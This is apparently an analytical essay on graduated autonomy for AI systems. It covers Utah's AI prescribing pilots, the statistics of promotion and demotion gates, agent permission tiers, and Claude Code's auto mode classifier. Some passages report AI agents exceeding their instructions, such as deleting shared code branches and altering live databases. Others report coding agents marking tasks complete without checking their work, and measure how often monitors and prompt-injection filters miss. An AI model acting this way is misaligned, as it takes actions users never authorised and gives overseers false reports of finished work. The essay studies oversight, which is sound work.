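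The signed agreement partly supports her point about scope creep. Doctronic proposes "continuous improvement", with clinical outcomes feeding into the AI's training and regular updates to its guidelines. The agreement doesn't require the count of 250 to restart after such an update, so the software that enters the second phase could differ considerably from the version the physicians reviewed. California's mileage rule has the same gap, though a car company can't retrain its fleet on recent complaints as easily.

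The scope of the Doctronic pilot has narrowed so far. The state replaced one easy count with a separate count for each group and dropped two drugs from the formulary, butalbital (a headache medicine) and flecainide (for irregular heartbeat). But the programme around the pilot has expanded quickly, with Utah authorising its first renewals in October 2025 and its first new prescriptions within a year.

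### Medical records that the software doesn't have

The disagreement about clinical judgement is partly about information. In its *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain each patient's health record from their regular doctor.

Surescripts can show that a patient collected a drug, but a full health record can also show that the patient's kidney function is falling, their blood pressure is now too low, they are pregnant, or a hospital stopped the drug last month. The software includes questions about such things, but patients may not know the answers or may forget to mention something.

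The office compared three options:

- **A.** Doctronic may renew only if it can retrieve the record or the patient accepts a free video appointment with one of its clinicians.
- **B.** Doctronic must recommend one of these on the first or second visit, and must record the reason if the patient declines.
- **C.** Nothing changes.

The office recommended B. It argued that ordinary practice is no better, since covering doctors often approve refills in batches without much review, telehealth companies renew drugs for people they have never met, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. It also argued that B would improve access, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. The office cited an estimate that failure to take prescribed medicine contributes to around 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. If easier renewals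 prevented even a small share of these deaths, a few extra prescribing errors could be worth accepting.

The comparison with ordinary practice is fair up to a point, and the memorandum describes its limits. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. A history of test results also matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic deals with.

Under option A, a patient with no regular doctor could still take the free video appointment. The option would exclude only people who had no retrievable record and declined the appointment, which weakens the access argument against it.

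The office's main safety argument is that the formulary already leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the office's own proposed rules suggest that some remain. In the same memorandum, the office lists kidney function as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the formulary. It also sensibly proposes that patients taking certain blood thinners have current laboratory results on file, and that patients taking the diuretic chlorthalidone have a blood test within 30 days of their first refill.

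For the blood thinners, the office also proposed that the software ask about signs of bleeding before each refill and escalate if the patient reports any. The first fill would last 30 days, and a physician would have to see the patient at about day 90. For steroids such as prednisone, the office wanted to bar the software from renewing short courses. Setting limits drug by drug seems better than applying a single rule to 191 drugs. A natural extension would be to apply option B during prior review and require option A before a higher-risk group advances.

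The missing records also affect the trial's evidence. If the reviewing physician can't see a blood test either, the physician may make the same mistake as the software, and the two will agree. Requiring records might therefore lower the agreement rate while making patients safer, because doctors would start catching those mistakes.

The memorandum supports Mello's concern about accountability. In its terms of service, Doctronic claimed that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and exempting renewals under the pilot from the cap. The office's FAQ now describes a contractual ban on broad disclaimers of liability for medical harm.

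### Nolla Health's gate

On 5 October 2026 Utah announced three more pilots. Nolla Health's pilot goes furthest, with an app that diagnoses acne and writes first-time prescriptions for it. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) summarises the terms.

The patient photographs their face from five angles and fills in a medical history. The app then scores the acne's severity and picks a treatment from a list of eight medicines, all creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). It can't prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, and it must turn away or escalate patients who are children, have severe acne, or are pregnant or breastfeeding. Nolla calls these exclusions hard stops.

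In KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), Zach Boyd, who directs the office, defended the choice of acne, saying it is common and comparatively low risk. Acne is a good place to start because the likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, which usually go away when the patient stops using the cream. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, still doubts that an AI tool can meet the standards required of doctors.

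| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Prior review | 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions per medication group | 100 patients |
| Retrospective review of every case | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Sampled review | 5 to 10% each month | At least 10% each month |
| Pass mark | None in the signed agreement | 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |
| Automatic return to full prior review | None in the signed agreement | After a severe adverse event, critical failure or data breach |

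The first stage lasts four weeks and covers at least 100 patients, according to The Western Journal's *AI Is Replacing Doctors Already*, which cites the agreement. During that stage, two physicians must approve each prescription. To move on, Nolla must meet both conditions in the table and get the office's approval. These requirements are much better than Doctronic's because Nolla can fail to meet them. The company must report severe problems within 24 hours, and the report triggers the return to full review.

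To estimate how often the app would fail, suppose each patient produces one decision, and physicians either agree with it or don't. With 100 patients, the app passes if there are at most five disagreements. The last column covers the second stage, assuming the same 95% threshold applies to its 400 patients, which would allow up to 20 disagreements.

| True agreement rate | Passes with 100 patients | Passes with 400 patients |
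|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6% | under 0.1% |
| 93% | 29% | 7% |
| 95% | 62% | 56% |
| 97% | 92% | 99% |
| 98% | 98% | over 99.9% |

The first stage stops most apps whose true rate is 90%, but it also stops 38% of apps whose true rate is 95%, the state's standard. An app needs a true rate of about 97% to pass reliably. Erring toward stopping apps is right for a gate that removes prior review, because an app that narrowly fails can stay at the first stage while it collects more evidence.

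If an app barely passes, with 95 agreements out of 100, the result establishes at 95% confidence only that its true agreement rate is above roughly 90%.

The wording "at least 100 patients" may let Nolla keep adding patients and apply to advance as soon as its running rate reaches 95%. An app with a true rate of 93% would then eventually pass about 42% of the time, up from 29% with exactly 100 patients. The state can prevent this by fixing the number of patients for each attempt in advance, and a number larger than 100 would be better. The office's FAQ describes the evidence for the first promotion as covering "hundreds of cases", which is hard to reconcile with a first stage of 100 patients.

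Whether the app passes may depend on how the state combines the two physicians' reviews of each prescription. If each physician independently agrees with the app 97% of the time, both agree with it only 94% of the time. The app would then probably pass if the state averaged the two verdicts, but more likely than not fail if it required both physicians to agree. It is unclear from the summaries of the agreement which method the state uses.

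The second physician could also help the state measure how often doctors agree with each other, if both doctors prescribe separately before seeing the app's choice. If they agree 90% of the time, it makes little sense to demand 95% from the app. If they agree 99% of the time, an app at 95% is clearly doing worse than a second doctor would.

Only patients who should trigger a hard stop can test the hard-stop rule, so the rule's strength depends on how many of them are among the first 100. If there are ten and the app catches them all, the upper limit on its miss rate is still 26%. Testers could check the app far better by running hundreds of made-up pregnant or underage patients through it before launch, though this wouldn't cover a patient who doesn't yet know she is pregnant or who lies about her age.

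Four weeks should be long enough to notice peeling skin among the early patients, but it is probably too short to learn whether the acne gets better. Patients who join in the last week will have had only a few days of treatment. As with the email agent, the gate needs a follow-up period after the last case.

### August AI, Expect Fitness and the outside evaluators

The other two pilots announced in October start the same way. August AI renews existing prescriptions for adults in stable health and, according to Holland & Knight, screens for suicidal thoughts as well as drug interactions. Prescribers approve each refill at first and later move to retrospective review.

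Expect Fitness uses a questionnaire about pelvic pain, incontinence or recovery after childbirth to assign a diagnosis code and draft a home exercise plan. Physical therapists review the plans in the first phase. HealthDay reports that both companies need written approval from regulators before they can reduce human review. An earlier pilot, with Legion Health, covers refills of psychiatric medicines.

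The process around the agreements has improved since the argument with the medical board. The board now has a working group that discusses proposals with the office. Nolla met the board before getting approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions. This partly fixes the problem of a company's own doctors reviewing its work.

The office also plans to have outside evaluators vet new proposals. For the acne and physical therapy pilots, its FAQ describes auditing firms and academic health organisations that examine de-identified decision logs and try to break the safeguards. Two large health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, have signed agreements to test AI tools and report their findings to the state. Auditors who have only the logs can check whether the reported agreement rate is accurate and whether the app missed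 a hard stop that the patient's answers should have triggered. Evaluators with access to hospital records could add the most, because they can also check whether the patient got better.

Doctronic's pilot was still in its first phase in late April 2026, and its initial 12 months ended in October. According to the FAQ, the pilot would not renew automatically, and the office would decide whether to continue it. Nolla began offering prescriptions on 5 October, so it could not complete a four-week first stage before 2 November. Its agreement runs for a year and can be extended for up to two more.

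## Promotion rules written into agent software

Officials in Utah decide whether Nolla's app may move to its next stage. In several recent designs, the software around an agent handles part of this kind of decision. It counts corrections, checks whether the agent qualifies for more autonomy, and can take autonomy away without human approval. Designers have to state the promotion rule exactly for the software to apply it, so anyone can calculate which agents it would promote.

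### Four tiers for each skill

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives the most complete rule. Its agent learns a professional's way of working, first by watching and later from corrections to its drafts. The agent has a separate permission tier for each skill, so it could answer payment queries alone while a clerk still approves everything it writes about disputes.

| Tier | What the agent does | What the person does |
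|---|---|---|
| Pre-L0, observe only | Watches people work and produces nothing | Guides the agent |
| L0, sandbox | Writes isolated drafts | Reviews every draft |
| L1, draft | Prepares outputs for real use | Approves each output before it has any outside effect |
| L2, autonomous | Acts alone under continuous monitoring | Steps in only for exceptions |

L0 and L1 are both forms of prior review. The move to L2 skips retrospective review of every case, so an organisation that adopts this design should add it.

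The step from Pre-L0 to L0 takes only a person's permission after a period of observation. Every later promotion also depends on evidence. The software divides the outputs for a skill into non-overlapping windows of N outputs each, and calculates the share in each window that needed a human correction. The agent moves up after a window only if:

1. its correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier
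2. its correction rate is at or below a set threshold
3. enough of the outputs reach an acceptable quality score, if the organisation has a validated scorer
4. a person has authorised the promotion and the system has recorded it.

The software automatically moves a skill down a tier when the correction rate exceeds a separate limit, or when the inputs differ too much from known ones. To regain the tier, the agent must meet all the conditions again and receive a new authorisation.

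The separate count for each skill is a strength, and Utah added a similar feature to Doctronic's pilot only after signing the agreement. But Weber and Taneja give no value for N, either correction limit, or the share of outputs that must score well, so two companies could follow the rule and run very different trials.

### Which agents the rule promotes

An agent that never needs a correction can never leave L0, because its correction rate is zero in every window and so never falls.

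An agent whose true correction rate is above the threshold can still meet it by chance. Suppose each window has 50 outputs and the threshold is 5%, which allows at most two corrections. An agent with a true correction rate of 8% meets the threshold in about 23% of windows, so about 92% of such agents meet it at least once in ten windows. Adding the comparison with an earlier window helps only a little, because the 8% agent still meets both conditions in 19% of the windows where a comparison is possible, and about 80% of such agents do so at least once in ten windows.

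| True correction rate | Meets the threshold | Meets the threshold and beats the earlier window | Does both at least once in ten windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | over 99.9% | 5% | 29% |
| 1% | 99% | 27% | 93% |
| 3% | 81% | 37% | 98% |
| 8% | 23% | 19% | 80% |

In any one comparison, the agent that needs correcting in 8% of cases is about four times as likely to qualify as the one that needs correcting in 0.1%. The person who authorises promotions could prevent the worst outcomes by looking at all ten windows instead of only the one that qualified. Otherwise the company is in effect checking repeatedly until the results look good. That person can't help the flawless agent, because the rule requires authorisation in addition to the other conditions and doesn't let it replace them.

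Weber and Taneja chose a gap of three windows to allow for normal variation while still detecting real improvement. Improvement is a good reason to keep training an agent, but promotion should depend on how good the agent is now. The company could pool the outputs instead of comparing windows. With windows of 50, the original rule can't promote an agent before the fourth window, by which time the agent has produced 200 outputs. A single check that allows at most ten corrections in those 200 would always pass the flawless agent, and would pass the 3% agent 96% of the time and the 8% agent 7% of the time.

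Weber and Taneja's experiment doesn't test the promotion rule. One language model (Qwen) answered 40 to 60 prompts per arm, and another (Gemma) graded the answers from 0 to 1 on six qualities. The average grade rose from 0.717 with simple document retrieval to 0.957 after the system had learned the professional's methods. The paper reports no confidence intervals and describes the results as an illustration. In some arms, Gemma also ranked the candidate answers, and choosing the ones it graded highest would raise its grades whether or not a person would have preferred them.

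When the experiment switched to prompts on a new topic, the average quality score fell only to 0.930, but the score for staying within safe limits fell to 0.870. A company that required only an average of 0.9 would have missed the low safety score, so the scorer condition needs a separate limit for safety.

### When few corrections mean little checking

Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate may mean only that the reviewer has stopped checking, and say organisations must monitor how closely reviewers engage with the work.

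Researchers who study how people work with machines call the problem complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines it as monitoring an automated system less often than one should and missing failures as a result. It affects experts as well as novices and is more likely when the system is very reliable. In one study the paper cites, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand. The review *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* adds that people can't sustain effective attention to rare, unpredictable events for hours.

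A clerk's checking may therefore get worse as the email agent gets better, and every error the clerk misses lowers the agent's correction rate. Suppose 8% of the agent's drafts are faulty in every window, and the clerk catches all the faults in the first window but only half by the fourth. The correction rate falls from 8% to 4%, and the agent's chance of meeting both conditions rises from 19% to 59%, even though the agent hasn't improved.

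A company can't use the research to predict a reviewer's attention from the agent's reliability, so it has to measure its own reviewers. *Understanding Is Key* reports observations of signallers working with a real automated system, which only partly replicated the laboratory findings. Signallers who intervened often differed from those who rarely did more in how well they understood the automation than in how reliable they thought it was.

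It can do so with planted errors, also called seeded errors. Weber and Taneja recommend periodic seeded checks but don't say how to run them. Many airports use the method for baggage screening. Software adds images of guns or explosives to X-ray images of real bags, and tells the screener afterwards that the threat was fictional. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, screeners detect fewer threats when threats are rare. Adding fictional ones makes threats more common, gives screeners regular feedback and measures their performance. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, screeners have to retrain if their monthly score falls below a set standard.

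That paper also examines whether planted targets help people find targets that look different from them. In the accounts office, a clerk who gets good at spotting planted wrong dates might still miss a disclosure of another supplier's data, so the planted errors should include every kind that the guardrails count.

The accounts office could plant errors in 30 drafts a month, about one in 70. If the clerk catches 27 of them, the observed catch rate is 90%, and the true rate is probably above 76%. Dividing the agent's correction rate by the catch rate gives a better estimate of how often its drafts are wrong. If the correction rate is 4% and the clerk catches half the planted errors, probably about 8% of drafts are faulty. The gate should use the adjusted figure and exclude any window in which the clerk misses too many planted errors.

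Seeding needs some care:

- The software has to stop any planted error that the clerk approves, before a supplier sees it.
- Corrections of planted errors must not count against the agent.
- The seeds should resemble the agent's real mistakes, because a clerk can spot a crude fake and still miss a plausible wrong date.
- Seeds must stay out of any data the agent learns from.

The last precaution is essential in Weber and Taneja's system because it stores each human approval or correction as a full-weight example for later use. If the clerk missed a planted error, the agent would learn to make the same mistake.

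### Checking whether a coding agent checked its work

Software can record whether a coding agent ran or tested a program after editing it, which provides evidence that doesn't depend on a reviewer's attention. In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar K S (2026) propose gates based on these records.

A study of 45 real work sessions between one developer and the Copilot agent in the code editor VS Code covered 893 episodes in which the agent edited code. An estimated 23.4% of these ended without any check after the last edit (95% confidence interval: 17.1% to 35.7%). The agent also marked 322 to-do items complete after editing, 186 of them (58%) without any check between the edit and the mark.

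The estimate depends on what counts as a check. An early version of their software put the unchecked share at 42.1%, partly because it missed commands that build the program or load the changed file. After the first author audited samples and revised the rules, the figure fell to 25.1%, and correcting for the remaining errors gave 23.4%.

The proposal has five levels. At L0 the agent only suggests code, and at L1 it edits files under close human control. At L2 it hands back work without approval for each step, and a person reviews only the claims that lack proof or failed a check. At L3 several agents build on each other's work while a person audits samples, and at L4 they can merge and deploy code. Reaching L3 requires proof for at least 95% of completed tasks; in the pilot, 42% of to-do items had proof. An agent earns a level for one class of tasks at a time, and loses that level automatically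 if, for example, a model upgrade makes the agent skip more checks.

A check counts only if it ran after the last edit. Feng and colleagues apply the same principle to a whole agent by letting its certificate lapse after a change.

The prototype's main weakness is that it detects whether a check ran but not whether it passed, so a failed test counts as proof. Khan and Kumar K S plan to fix this early. Even then, an agent could satisfy the gate with trivial checks, such as loading the changed file without using it. Formal tests made up only 4.5% of the checks in their data. Khan and Kumar K S require results from an independent test of correctness at L4, but it would be safer to require them from L2, where a person stops reading every change. These gates are still proposals, and the pilot doesn't show that agents that pass them cause less harm.

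### Amazon's trust score

*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, proposes a design built around products that AWS sells. It includes no results.

The software scores each agent from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions. Accuracy makes up 25% of the score, safety, consistency and compliance 20% each, and efficiency 15%. New agents start with read-only access. The tier for scores above 40 lets an agent write data, with human approval for high-risk actions. The tier above 70 also lets it execute and modify, and the tier above 90 gives it full access, with people auditing its actions only afterwards.

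A dangerous agent can get a high weighted average. With perfect marks for everything else, a safety score of 55 gives a total of 91, which is in the range for full access. AWS therefore sets a separate minimum safety score that high scores elsewhere can't offset, like a hard guardrail in a product experiment. AWS doesn't say what the minimum is.

Promotion requires the score to stay above the threshold for the entire window. If this means 50 consecutive scores, each covering the last 50 actions, the decision depends on 99 actions. Even if none of them was dangerous, the true rate of dangerous actions could still be about 3%, which is far too high for an agent with full access. A busy agent could also complete 99 actions in an hour, so the window needs a minimum duration.

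A more basic problem is that the evidence may not match the new permission. At the lowest tier, the agent can only read and list data, so its record there can't show whether it will write data correctly when it gains that permission next. Weber and Taneja's L0 is better in this respect because the agent practises the skill it will later use, in drafts that nobody sends.

AWS also uses human judgement in the safety score. If operators reject 30% of the agent's proposed actions, its safety score can't exceed 70. This cap disappears if operators approve actions without checking them. The design includes planted test cases, but they only test whether the agent calls the right tools. AWS customers would need to add their own cases to test whether operators notice errors.

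The best part of the design is its enforcement. A gateway outside the agent enforces the agent's current tier on each tool call, and the agent's tool list omits tools its tier forbids. When one agent delegates a task to another, the lower of their tiers applies. An agent therefore can't gain permissions by departing from its instructions or by asking a more trusted agent for help.

### Faster demotion than promotion

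Weber and Taneja require a person's approval to promote an agent but not to demote it, and AWS summarises its own rule as "promote slowly, demote immediately". The asymmetry makes sense because wrongly demoting a good agent does much less harm than failing to demote a bad one.

The demotion rule in *The Digital Apprentice* may rarely demote an agent at L2. The software can count a correction only if a person notices the error, and at L2 people look only at exceptions. Suppose the limit is 10%, so that six corrections in a window of 50 trigger a demotion, and the agent's true error rate jumps to 15%. The chance of a demotion in the next window is 78% if someone reads every output, but about 1 in 10,000 if someone reads one output in ten and the software still divides by all 50.

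The software should choose outputs for review at random and divide by the number that someone read. Filling a window of 50 reviewed outputs would then take 500 outputs, so the company also needs triggers that act after a single serious event, like the one in Nolla's agreement that restores full review.

AWS includes such triggers. An agent drops a tier if its safety score falls below the minimum or if a filter detects prompt injection, which is text that tries to give the agent unauthorised instructions. The filter looks for known phrases, so anyone who can email the accounts office might be able to demote its agent by including one. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) calls this an authority-denial attack and recommends treating confirmed failures differently from ambiguous signs. If an email contains a suspicious phrase, the accounts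 office could restrict how the agent replies to that sender until a person has reviewed the message.

A gap between the scores for promotion and demotion also prevents constant switching between tiers. In AWS's design, an agent needs a score of 76 to enter the third tier but keeps its place until the score falls below 71.

Demotion also has to apply to actions that are already waiting. For example, an agent might lose its permission to pay while a payment that a person approved is still in the queue. Shajari's software gives the agent's authority a version number that increases whenever the authority changes, and it labels each approved action with the version number at the time of approval. In a test with a simulated broker, the software rejected an order with an old number before it reached the broker. This check can't recall an order that a real broker has already accepted.

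### Evidence that no longer applies

An agent's record can lose its value even if the agent hasn't failed. Shajari's software uses evidence to justify autonomy only if the evidence is valid, meaning authentic and in date, and also applies to the current system and conditions. A test from March may still be a true record in June, but it is poor evidence about an agent whose instructions and memory have changed since.

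In the tests, evidence from normal markets qualified a trading agent to place live orders of up to $10,000. When market conditions became unfamiliar, the software stopped live trading and limited the agent to proposing practice orders of up to $1,000. It restored the agent's earlier permissions when normal conditions returned. Replacing the agent's model also reduced its permissions, while changing a dashboard's colour theme had no effect.

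The same evidence can justify different permissions for different owners. Under a more tolerant policy, the agent could keep trading live in the unfamiliar market, with a $5,000 limit.

These tests show that the software follows its rules when someone tells it what has changed, but not that it would detect a real change in the market. Someone also has to list in advance what each piece of evidence depends on, and the software won't respond to a change in any dependency left off the list. Shajari, who has pending patents on related methods, didn't test gradual promotion.

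Restoring the trading agent's permissions without a new trial was reasonable because it hadn't made any errors and conditions were again the same as when the old evidence was collected. An agent that loses its tier because of errors should earn it back with new cases.

Simulated trading can show that an agent stays within its limits, but not how it handles a partly filled order or a broker's system failure. Shajari therefore suggests moving from simulation to small, closely watched live trades.

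An expiry date for cases helps with changes nobody thought to list. Weber and Taneja define a window by its number of outputs, so a skill the agent uses once a week takes almost a year to fill a window of 50. The workplace may have changed a lot since the oldest cases. The accounts office could, for instance, stop counting cases after six months and use sampled review to get new ones.

### Which changes restart the count

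The count should restart when a change could plausibly alter the errors the gate measures. For the email agent, this suggests the following rules.

| Change | What happens to the old cases |
|---|---|
| New model, including an upgrade | Restart the count for every skill |
| Reworded instructions | Keep the cases if the new version passes a fixed set of tests; restart any skill whose results get worse |
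| New tool, such as one that changes supplier records | Restart the skills that can use it |
| Lower limit or fewer permissions | Keep the cases |
| New kind of task, such as contract disputes | Start a separate count at zero |
| Temporary unfamiliar conditions, such as a payment system failure | Suspend the affected autonomy and keep the cases for when normal conditions return |
| New definition of an error | Reclassify the old cases or restart |
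| New reviewer | Keep the cases, but measure the reviewer's catch rate before adding more |
| Change to the display only | Keep the cases |

A new model needs the strictest treatment because it can change the agent's behaviour on every task, including those the old model did very well. A fixed set of tests can reveal an obvious decline, but it doesn't replace the months of real emails. The company can shorten the delay by running the new model in shadow while the old one keeps working.

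AWS tests each change to an agent's prompt, configuration or tools before release, and one unauthorised tool call in an adversarial test blocks the new version. AWS doesn't describe resetting the agent's score after an update. If the score carries over, half of it still comes from the old version after the new one has taken 25 actions.

Agents that learn from corrections are harder to deal with. Weber and Taneja's agent starts using corrections within hours, so a company that restarted the count after every change would never finish a window. The company could instead hold new corrections until the end of each window and add them all at once, so that every output in a window comes from the same version of the agent.

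Shajari would also let old evidence remain valid if it explicitly covers the kind of change that has occurred. This could work for routine additions to the agent's memory, provided the trial ran with the same kind of learning switched on. The exception is much less convincing for the later phase of Weber and Taneja's design, which uses the accumulated corrections to retrain the model. They reject an update if its quality scores fall, but a retrained model can make new errors that the scorer doesn't recognise, so the model's count should go back to zero.

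## Coding agents and the permissions users give them

Many programmers widen their coding agents' permissions by changing a setting when they get tired of approving commands. They do this without a gate or an evaluation window.

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, reads and edits files and runs commands on the programmer's computer. The programmer chooses how often it has to stop and ask for permission. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes six settings for this.

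| Mode | What runs without the user's approval | Closest kind of review |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Mostly reading; the agent stops before most edits, commands and network access | Prior review |
| Accept edits | Also edits and common file commands inside the project folder | Retrospective review, if the user reads the edits |
| Plan | Research; edits normally wait until the user approves a plan | Prior review of the plan |
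| Auto | Routine actions, and others that a second AI model (the classifier) allows | Prior review by software |
| Don't ask | Only actions that need no approval or that someone allowed in advance | None, but with narrow permissions |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | None |

The last two modes let the agent run without a reviewer, but "don't ask" restricts what it can do. Users and administrators can also forbid particular actions, and those rules apply in every mode.

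A user can switch permission modes with a keystroke in the middle of a task. When Claude Code asks to run a shell command, it can also offer an option that both approves the command and switches to auto mode, so a user can widen the agent's permissions based on a single command.

### How approval changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from late 2025 and early 2026. It covers interactive Claude Code sessions, which Anthropic can follow from start to finish, and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers built on its models. Anthropic can't reliably link the sampled calls into sessions, so it had Claude rate each one separately for risk, autonomy and human involvement.

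People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used automatic approval for every action in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. Anthropic suggests that people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

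That is plausible, but the data can't establish it. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have approved everything automatically from the start. If 20% of new users do so, and they are 2.7 times as likely as the others to reach 750 sessions, they will make up 40% of the users who reach it, even if no one changes their habits. Following the same users over time would separate the two explanations.

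The interruptions are also hard to interpret. In 32% of cases the user was adding technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study doesn't count harmful actions that users failed to stop, so a higher interruption rate could mean better supervision or just harder tasks.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. The rise was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that models can handle more autonomy than users give them. Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But that estimate is for a 50% success rate in tests where mistakes had no real consequences,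 so it is weak support for reducing review.

People appeared to be involved in 87% of the customers' agents' calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where mistakes are probably harder to spot. About 8,000 of the sampled calls (0.8%) appeared irreversible. Anthropic says Claude tended to overestimate human involvement and couldn't always distinguish real actions from tests.

### What people catch when they approve commands

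Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic attributes this partly to approval fatigue, in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high acceptance rate alone doesn't prove fatigue.

An experiment described in the August announcement is better evidence, because it works like a test with seeded errors. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use the agent for coding work and made one permission prompt per session show a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% of the commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's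 classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Having a tester check the commands as well would hardly have helped. Testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6% of dangerous commands.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a programmer protecting a company database might do much better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was announcing that auto mode would become the default. But a catch rate of 13.6% is low enough that any organisation relying on permission prompts should run the same test on its own staff.

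People seem to review larger decisions more carefully. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach, but the rejection suggests that they read it. An organisation with limited reviewing time could have people review plans and irreversible actions, and let software check the routine commands.

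### Auto mode's measured errors

Auto mode allows reading and most edits inside the project, and sends riskier actions to the classifier. The classifier looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible, aimed outside the user's environment or beyond what the user asked. Anthropic's engineers had seen Claude delete shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, and try to alter the structure of a live database. They call this behaviour overeager because the agent is trying to help but exceeds its instructions.

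The engineering account gives these results for the complete system:

| Test set | Cases | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions in Anthropic employees' sessions | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | 17% wrongly allowed |
| Artificial attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% wrongly allowed |

The most relevant test has the fewest cases, with only 52 actions, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. An employee refused each of these actions or someone flagged it later, so the set leaves out any harm that nobody noticed.

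Anthropic's classifier works in two steps. A fast filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. Adding a slower check of whatever the filter flagged cut wrongful blocks to 0.4%, which meant fewer interruptions, but raised misses to 17%. This tradeoff is reasonable if the alternative is no checking at all, and by August a quarter of interactive sessions were starting in bypass mode. It would be a bad choice for an agent that pays invoices. The engineers say that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, and that it doesn't replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

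Claude Code leaves auto mode and goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. If 0.4% of its actions are wrongly blocked, a harmless agent would need about 5,000 actions on average to collect 20 blocks, so this rule should rarely demote a harmless agent. But approving the next prompted action puts the agent back in auto mode, and a user who approves 97% of prompts will usually approve that one too.

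Anthropic examined sessions from real use in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm. Among these flagged sessions, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The comparison can't show which mode is safer overall, because it doesn't give the flagging rates and users chose their own mode. For example, if the systems flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto mode sessions, there would be 6.3 seriously harmful flagged sessions per 100,000 in manual mode and 7.2 in auto mode.

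An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, also tested three Claude models in auto mode against 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts on each model succeeded. For each model, the upper 95% limit on the success rate is 0.4% if the attempts are independent, but 4% if all ten repeats of a scenario always turn out the same. Anthropic's latest models had also resisted all but 0.09% of the attacks with auto mode off, so the test is weak evidence of how much protection auto mode adds.

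Anthropic introduced auto mode gradually. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* offered it as a research preview to users on the Team plan and recommended using it in isolated environments. In August it became the default for individual and Team plans, and later versions made it the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan. However, the August announcement gives no pass mark set before the tests, and it compares auto mode with an average user clicking through prompts. Doing better than reviewers who catch 13.6% of dangerous commands is an easy test, so a company whose reviewers catch 80% should require much more.

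### Twice as many pull requests and less human review

Programmers usually submit their work as a *pull request*, a set of proposed changes that colleagues can review before merging them into the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study mentions no guardrail to match this success metric.

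Developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI tools probably account for only part of the increase. A comparison of each developer's output before and after adopting AI, adjusted for changes that affected everyone, gave a main estimate of 1.46 times as much output. Even that estimate is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

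Over the study period, the share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a review comment written by a person fell from 39% to 21%. The company's total volume grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, so people reviewed more pull requests than before, but the number with no human review rose roughly ninefold. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, about 11 had no human review, and the later period had 310, of which about 99 had none.

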